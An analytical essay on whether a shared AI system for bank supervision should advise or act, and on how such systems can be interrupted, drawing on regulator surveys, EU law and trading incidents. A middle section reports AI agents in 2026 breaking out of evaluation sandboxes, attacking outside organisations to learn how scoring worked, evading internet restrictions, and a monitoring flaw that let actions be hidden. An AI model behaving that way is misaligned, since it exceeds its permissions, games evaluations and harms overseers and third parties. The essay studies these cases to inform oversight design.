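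One of Branwen's examples from practice is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human players and became superhuman only when it played against itself and explored positions that no human game had contained. He adds that records of expert behaviour have large gaps, because experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes. A system that has learned only from such records may do badly as soon as something unusual happens.

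He also offers a short proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer.

A tool could recommend that its controller let it act directly. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the controller's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anything else the controller owns. So when the supervisor asks how to stop bank runs, the system might recommend that she let it watch the payments and freeze them. It could recommend this without wanting power, and the plan might in fact stop more runs.

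*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that systems tend to behave more like agents as engineers train them to be more effective, whether or not anybody wants them to. It also gives a simpler cause, that AI companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them. The second claim is easy to confirm, but whether the first holds depends on how a system is trained, and Bengio and colleagues designed their predictor to avoid this effect.

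### Keeping the acting part separate

Branwen's proof compares how well the two kinds of system perform. It leaves out the harm done by mistakes while the agent is still learning when to hold back, and Branwen himself says it assumes enough data to learn this. An agent may learn when to stay still from ten thousand parking manoeuvres, but no country has had that many bank runs for an agent to learn from.

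Many of his examples also involve no power over the outside world. A program that decides to read a paragraph twice is making a choice, but it doesn't need the ability to move money to do so. A bank can therefore get most of the gain in intelligence without granting write access. The hard cases fall between internal choices and outside actions, such as a request for extra records that might alert a bank's staff. Freezing a few banks and watching the results would be the most informative way to learn what a freeze does, but nobody should let the system run that experiment.

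Another reply is that separate programs can do the understanding and the acting. Some researchers expect most of the intelligence to come from very large models trained to predict fixed data. A much smaller program can get a plan from such a model, have the model criticise it, carry out a step and start again. People can read this smaller program line by line and change it, which they cannot do with the model.

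For the bank freeze, the outer program might query the model for the probability of a run and the probability that a freeze would stop it. It would freeze transfers only if both probabilities exceeded 90%, and never for more than an hour. High-frequency trading already works roughly this way, with programs that act on their own within narrow limits.

This is a good argument for building agents that way, but the result is still an agent. The outer program and the model together choose and carry out steps, and Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to agents built on top of their predictor. People can read the outer program, but most of the judgment happens in the model. If the model wrongly gives both answers as 95%, the outer program will freeze the wrong bank even though it is working as designed.

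It is also unclear how much the model in the middle would behave like a tool. Branwen says he found this worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Bengio and colleagues intend their records of who said what to prevent this kind of imitation.

Drexler expected narrow tools to win commercially despite this. Branwen himself lists forces that could slow the change, including regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries that many systems might fail together, but he thinks the pressure will remain. Whether it can overcome these obstacles depends on institutions, and the best figures come from banks.

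### What banks have handed over

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms' conduct, asked 118 firms how they used AI. According to the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making. The other 45% involved none, although not all of those advised someone about to make a decision. Of the automated uses, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% were fully autonomous.

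Those figures mostly describe AI from before agents became common. The two regulators published their next survey on 26 October 2026, with answers from 196 firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a lawyers' review of recent developments, warns that the mix of firms and the questions had changed, so comparisons with 2024 need care. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The 2% reported in 2024 was a share of uses rather than firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that autonomy stayed the same.

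Firms were most cautious about steps that move money. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents, including those only planned, to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. Firms were much more willing to use agents for coding, internal work and customer messages.

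Other surveys seem to contradict this. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave the agents autonomy. The results could both be right, because the British survey's figure refers to broad autonomy, while an agent that files an email without asking has only some.

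The word "using" is just as vague. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* mentions a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that over half of firms were experimenting, with around 21% past the pilot stage. The firms furthest along were probably young technology companies selling products for narrow, repeatable tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* adds that most uses of AI were in the back office, for jobs such as software engineering and managing data.

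Branwen's prediction therefore fits half of the evidence. Firms have adopted agents quickly where a mistake does little damage, but still have people approve payments and trades. As he expected, this is presumably partly because of regulation and the fear of a large loss. The surveys also rely on firms' own reports, and a firm can truthfully report that a person makes the decision even if that person approves every recommendation within seconds.

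### Payments, credit and trading

Supervisors do not expect this caution to last in its present form. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told central bankers on 30 June 2026 that customers and merchants had so far used AI agents mainly for recommendations, with people carrying out the transaction (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were now working to automate that last step, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk jobs such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly.

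Breeden then said that relying on a person to approve everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. CNA saw this as a possible change of course, since the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. The Bank had heard similar doubts about human approval from banks in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that participants thought agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, because they could no longer understand the inner workings of complex models well enough to approve the models in the traditional way.

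There is a good case for this, because a person who approves four hundred payments a day adds little, and a firm limit on each payment may add a lot. But the argument only works if the monitoring happens. Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the 2026 survey more often had human approval and reviews before a system went into use than monitoring and periodic reviews afterwards. Only 24% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they bought from outside, compared with 77% for those they had built. A bank that removed the approving official today might not yet be carrying out the checks meant to replace her.

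Speed is most likely to win out over human review in lending. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) quotes Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the AI company Taktile, as arguing that AI's real advantage is shorter decision times, and that a small business might hear about a loan within five minutes instead of 14 days. He has an interest in saying so, but a business owner who needs the money would probably agree. A lender also makes thousands of loans and finds out who repays them, so it can measure whether its reviewers improve the decisions and remove the reviewers if they don't. Nobody can measure this for bank failures, so the bank supervisor's official may keep her job longer.

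In a report described by PYMNTS, the FCA's Sheldon Mills expects people to let agents manage their finances within agreed limits. He sees benefits for people who never switch to a better account or cannot afford advice, but also a risk of personalised manipulation. A customer's agent might consult the central system. If the system rates a bank as weak and a million agents have instructions to move savings out of weak banks, the rating could start a run before any official has read it.

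In October 2026 four British regulators, including the FCA, said jointly that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation that deploys it, as Legal 500 reports. The FCA also said that its rules on reporting major incidents would cover significant AI failures and near misses. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for firms and technology providers that develop agents for finance. Jonathan Hall, a departing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, took a calmer view in a speech that month. He said that delegation is old, as is the risk that whoever receives a task has different aims from whoever gave it, and he did not ask for new rules.

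British regulation also distinguishes between kinds of answer. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that tools which give general information, rather than a recommendation to an individual, fall outside regulation. He thought Parliament might eventually have to move this boundary. A system that tells a customer which banks are weak may therefore be unregulated, while one that tells her to move her savings may be regulated, although she will probably do the same thing in either case.

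### When the score is the decision

European law already treats a credit score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case that settled this, *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

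The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score produced by the German agency SCHUFA counted as such a decision, partly to close a gap in protection. If the lender alone had been treated as making the decision, the applicant could have asked only the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain it, because the decision would have been the lender's.

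The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law validly authorised such decisions.

Suppose the central system rates how likely each bank customer is to commit fraud, and a bank closes almost every account with a high rating. The system's operator may then be making automated decisions about thousands of people it has never dealt with, only because of how the bank's staff use the ratings. The court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. A bank whose staff look at other evidence and quite often keep an account open despite a high rating would have a good argument that they still make the decisions.

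Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Assessing a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, although detecting fraud does not. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each decision, so a bank could comply while using a system that acts on its own under good supervision.

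Banks do not have to comply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so credit scoring falls under the earlier one. Until then, a rejected borrower has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling.

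### What intelligence services admit to

Intelligence services publish no survey like the Bank of England's. The systems they have acknowledged mostly advise. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of American analysts were using Osiris, a CIA program that summarises public and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had set up a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. The model could read files but not learn from them, so that one user's secrets would not turn up in another user's answers.

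Microsoft's arrangement is close to the mildest form of the central system, one that can only read data and answer questions. But agencies have good reason to announce harmless systems and keep quiet about others, so these examples cannot show how common such restraint is.

Rules that reserve a decision for people mostly concern weapons. The US Defense Department's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target. A White House framework of October 2024 was stricter about nuclear weapons and barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to the president's decision to use them. Neither document covers an analyst who asks which depositors have links to a foreign government. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because it exempts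 systems used exclusively for national security.

Branwen expected military organisations to give up human control under pressure of work. He wrote that the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and that those it had were increasingly approving decisions without scrutiny. Intelligence agencies have a milder version of this shortage, because they cannot employ enough people to read everything they collect. But they have less need to act within seconds, and can usually let an analyst spend a day on a report about a depositor unless they are trying to stop an attack.

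A connection to the banks can remove the delay between advice and action. Suppose the system suggests a name for a watch list, an analyst adds it, and every bank's software blocks the customer's account within a minute. Formally, the system still only advises the intelligence service, and the banks only follow a list. But if the analyst accepts nearly all the suggestions, the system is in effect blocking accounts, though neither institution decided to let it.

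### Agents that got out in 2026

Several agents reached outside systems without permission in 2026 while AI companies were testing or training them. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

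On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. The earliest of these evaluations was in April. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), software from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

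OpenAI also had trouble with its agents outside such evaluations. The Associated Press reported in September that they had probed US government websites during the summer. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work.

These cases are better evidence than the o3 result, where a model changed a timer inside a test, because they affected real organisations. They show that engineers at two leading companies believed they had confined their agents and were wrong. A bank that says an agent has no access to the payment network may be just as wrong, and it probably has fewer specialists who could find out. The Hugging Face case also shows that limiting each agent may not be enough if hundreds can work together.

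The incidents are weaker evidence about what an agent would do in ordinary work. In the evaluations, the companies had asked the agents to attack computers, and the agents attacked the wrong ones. An agent that arranges loan payments has no instruction to attack anything. Nobody has published how many similar runs ended without trouble, so the rate of such incidents is unknown.

All of these systems could use tools. A model that only returns text to a person cannot break into another company's computer, however capable it is, because nothing carries out what it writes. In this respect, the incidents support keeping the central system as an adviser. But none of them depended on persuading a reader, so they do not show that the system's answers would be honest or that officials would check them.

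Limiting the system to answering questions no longer provides protection if a client feeds the answers to its own agent. To know whether the system is still only an adviser, the operator would have to test what each client's software does with the answers, and repeat the test whenever that software changes.

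## Whether a shared system can be interrupted or switched off

Suppose the operator tests a client bank's software and finds that it closes accounts whenever the central system rates them as risky, and that many of the ratings are wrong. The operator can cut off that bank or switch off the whole system. But the damage may be done before anyone decides to do either, or the other clients may be unable to work without the system. If dozens of institutions have already acted on the same answer, switching off the system will not undo what they did.

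### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. The program was supposed to fill 212 small customer orders, but in about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) puts Knight's loss at over $460 million.

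The fault began when a technician copied new software to seven of the program's eight servers and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting meant to turn on the new software turned on the old code there. That code had once counted completed trades and stopped when an order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the code again, so the server kept sending orders.

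Knight could have disconnected the program from the market. Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. Technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

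Wiener had warned that a switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. Knight's staff knew something was wrong, but they tried to understand the fault before disconnecting the program. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

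An automatically enforced limit would probably have prevented most of the loss. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit in about a second. A program could have blocked further orders at that point without any information about the eighth server.

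### Five seconds in the flash crash

A safeguard of this kind did work on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. US share prices plunged that afternoon and recovered much of the loss within minutes. An investor's program was selling E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought at first, then sold heavily and passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

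At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. The SEC and CFTC (2010), the two US regulators that investigated the crash, also date the rebound from the pause in their slides.

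The five-second pause broke the cycle of sales and gave buyers' orders time to arrive. It did not require anyone to work out what was happening, which nobody could have done in that time. This is a plausible explanation of why prices turned when they did, but a single crash cannot show what would have happened without the pause, and prices might have turned anyway.

The pause did not end the selling by the investor's program, which continued until 2:51, and a second crisis was beginning in individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

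Mechanical limits can therefore stop faults that people are too slow to stop, provided that the fault shows up as a number software can check immediately. If separate software lets the central system freeze no more than two banks a day, a fault cannot make it freeze forty in a day. A fault can still make it freeze the wrong bank, because the software only counts freezes and does not check whether each one is correct.

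The designers must also decide what the central system's emergency brake should stop. Traders lose little if trading stops for five seconds, but people don't receive their wages if all payments stop for a day. The brake should therefore usually block new freezes and let payments continue, although during a real bank run this could let money leave a failing bank.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

An automatic shutdown can also fail. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026 and received its first reply at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The software that should have ended the run failed to do so, which left staff confused about whether to end it themselves. Someone stopped it by hand at 12:34.

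OpenAI already expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) had reported in August. They should therefore have stopped the run by about 10:35, 30 minutes after the reviewer saw the alert. The delay seems to have done little harm, since the agent's first question to the chatbot was about the capital of France. But OpenAI still took more than three times as long to stop its program as Knight did, even though it had an alert, a rule and a working manual switch.

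TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and running its most capable models with tools. By that description, the models could still have answered questions without tools. But Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) quotes the company's Micah Carroll as writing that "all inference" for those models had stopped. Inference means running a model at all, so on a literal reading the pause stopped the models from answering questions as well as from using tools.

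OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had promised that before resuming it would confirm that it had closed the gap and test its defences further. It set teams of agents to look for ways out, and they found some. OpenAI had kept a few connections to services for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every one of these services.

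The models got back only some of their powers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, where models in training can use browsers and run code without reaching live websites. A supervisor could restore the central system in a similar way, first letting it draft freezes using a copy of the banks' records, then reconnecting it to the real ones only after people had checked its work.

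News reports give no total cost for the September pause, but they include estimates for related work. Help Net Security reported that the monitoring OpenAI expanded in August added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pause also delayed research, possibly including safety research.

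OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training, and announced it only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal system during an earlier review. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

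American legislators want to make off switches compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. A proposal in New York would require a switch on every AI system sold in the city. Infobae objects that OpenAI already had a switch and was slow to use it. This is a good objection, and such a law would do more if it also specified who must press the switch and how soon. Frequent false alarms would still be harmful, especially if pressing the switch shut down a service that others needed.

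### When clients cannot work without it

The pause was easier for OpenAI because it concerned the company's own research. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the resulting changes affected research environments separate from those customers use. Switching off a system that banks rely on every day would be much harder.

The failure of a common supplier in July 2024 gives an idea of the cost. CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software runs on many firms' computers, sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and some customers needed days to recover. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft,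 lost $5.4 billion, of which banks lost more than $1 billion.

AI services fail too. During a ChatGPT outage in 2025, OpenAI recorded the first problems soon after 8:30 Central European time and reported only at 19:20 that it had applied a fix and was monitoring the recovery, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Jazykový model ChatGPT postihly výpadky, část potíží přetrvává*. The article cites nearly 1,500 user complaints on one website but gives no figures for losses at banks. An outage of almost eleven hours would last the whole working day, too long for a supervisor who needs an answer before the day's payments go through.

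European regulators already treat dependence on suppliers as a danger to the financial system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial firms since January 2025, requires a bank to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports its critical work. It also puts the most important suppliers under direct EU oversight. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical, which lets the financial regulators set rules for it.

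These EU rules would help a bank that rents computing power, because it can prepare to move to another supplier. But the central system has no obvious replacement, since no other supplier would have the intelligence reports. The rules also do not cover an intelligence service that comes to depend on the system's answers.

Dependence can also make it reasonable to leave a system running after an alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one serious alert in ten is real, and that ignoring a real one costs €50 million. Ignoring an alert then costs €5 million on average. If switching the system off for a day costs €2 million, the operator should switch it off at every alert. Ten years later, when clients have let their analysts go, a day without the system might cost €10 million. Leaving it running would then cost less on average, even though the switch and the alerts work no worse than before.

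In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann imagined an AI called BoB, short for Bank of England bot, that helps to keep the financial system stable. BoB would do well at routine supervision, which has clear rules and plenty of data. Authorities might then trust it with more important decisions. But financial crises are rare and unlike one another, so BoB would have few useful examples to learn from. Its designers also couldn't fully specify its goals in advance, because governments often discover only during a crisis whom they want to save.

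BoB is a thought experiment, but the worry that people will trust a machine with harder tasks after it succeeds at easy ones seems well founded, since reviewers tend to relax when a system is usually right. In a 2024 article on how the authorities could respond to AI, Danielsson and Uthemann also doubted that an off switch would be as practical as a trading halt, because perhaps nobody would know how the financial system would work without one of its main AI systems.

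The supervisor can keep shutdown a practical option if her staff stay in practice at the work the system does. At OpenAI, agents already do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and employees use the human-run support channels less, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A supervisor who saves money the same way might find in an emergency that nobody remembers how to do the work.

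However, her staff could not replace the whole system. If it answers 400 questions a day and they can answer 10, they could answer only 110 of the 4,400 questions that would come up during an eleven-day pause, so they need to know beforehand which 110 matter most.

### One mistake in many banks

A shared system can cause a crisis even if each bank could manage without it. Danielsson and colleagues argue that AI systems may come to assess risk in similar ways, leading banks to buy the same assets in good times and sell them together in bad ones. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that firms using similar AI models could take increasingly similar positions and make a shock worse. In the Bank's 2024 survey of financial firms, three suppliers accounted for 44% of the AI models bought from outside.

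Testing each bank separately would miss this. Suppose, using invented numbers, each of twenty banks has a 5% chance of wrongly selling a certain bond on a given day. If the banks make their mistakes independently, there is only about a 0.3% chance that five or more sell on the same day. If they all follow one model, there is a 5% chance that all twenty do. Each bank makes the wrong sale equally often in either case, so its own records look the same. But a bond market that can absorb one seller may collapse when there are twenty.

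The same thing can happen with deposits if the system privately tells twenty corporate clients that a bank looks weak. The supervisor might then see the withdrawals before she learns what caused them.

Real banks would be less uniform than this. They have different customers and different amounts of cash, so the same forecast could lead one to sell and another to buy. People also panic together without a computer's advice, as depositors did at Silicon Valley Bank. None of this evidence measures the probability that a common AI model will cause a crisis. The figures on suppliers show how concentrated the market is, but two banks can buy the same model and use it for unrelated work.

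A central operator has one advantage here, which is that it can see when twenty clients are asking about the same bond, while no single bank can. It could warn the supervisor, or stagger its recommendations so that it doesn't tell all of them to sell within the same hour. But staggering them would mean deciding which bank sells first, and the banks that were told later would have good reason to object.

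Switching the system off is little help once the banks have begun selling bonds, because it does not undo the sales and all twenty banks lose their forecasts at the same moment. If the operator says it has found a fault, the banks may all try to reverse their trades. Without an explanation, each bank may suspect that the others know something and stop lending to them. The operator would do better to tell every client at the same time which answers were wrong and which it still trusts.

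Using different models would help more than a faster off switch. Some banks could consult a second system with different training and data, as Drexler proposed for checking answers. Banks could also agree to have their own analysts review their largest sales before making them. This would be slower and more expensive, and might seem wasteful in an ordinary year.

### Stopping an adviser and stopping an actor

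Suppose the operator switches off the central system at noon. If the system only gives advice, it stops giving new answers, but the morning's answers are still in use. An analyst is writing a report based on one. A bank's software has stored another and will keep blocking payments because of it until somebody stops it, much as the investor's program kept selling after the exchange's pause. To withdraw the wrong answers, the operator needs a record of who received each one, and clients need to know which of their decisions relied on those answers.

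The supervisor also loses any warnings the system would have given that afternoon. Her analysts can replace some of those warnings if they have direct access to the banks' accounts and still know how to read them. If she can see the accounts only through the central system, switching it off means losing both its advice and the evidence she needs to manage without it.

A system that acts on its own may leave work half finished when it is switched off. It might have frozen a bank and been due to release the payroll at one o'clock, or it might have given an official thirty minutes to veto another freeze and been switched off after twenty. Somebody must decide in advance whether the second freeze takes effect. It should probably lapse, because the people who could have explained or corrected it have just lost confidence in the system that proposed it.

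Stopping an actor does not undo what it has done, either. When Knight stopped its program, it still owned billions of dollars' worth of shares it had bought by mistake and owed others it had sold by mistake. After a wrong freeze, officials would have to find every payment it had held up, check which had since been sent another way, and release the rest. They would need a list of each action, its time and the records before it. The list must be kept where the system cannot change it, and officials must be able to open it while the system is off.

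They also need a way to lift a freeze without the system's help, and staff who have practised doing so. A supervisor could run a drill twice a year in which her officials work for a day without the system. The drill would show what they can no longer do without it, and might reveal that some client's software depends on the system in a way nobody had reported.

When something goes wrong, the operator can often start by removing the system's power to freeze banks while letting it answer questions, which disrupts clients much less than a complete shutdown. This is the right first step if the system has carried out a sound recommendation badly or exceeded its permissions. But if the answers are wrong, for example because of a corrupted data feed, officials who rely on them may order the same mistaken freezes themselves. The operator then has to stop the answers too, and may have to do so before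 anyone knows which kind of fault has occurred.
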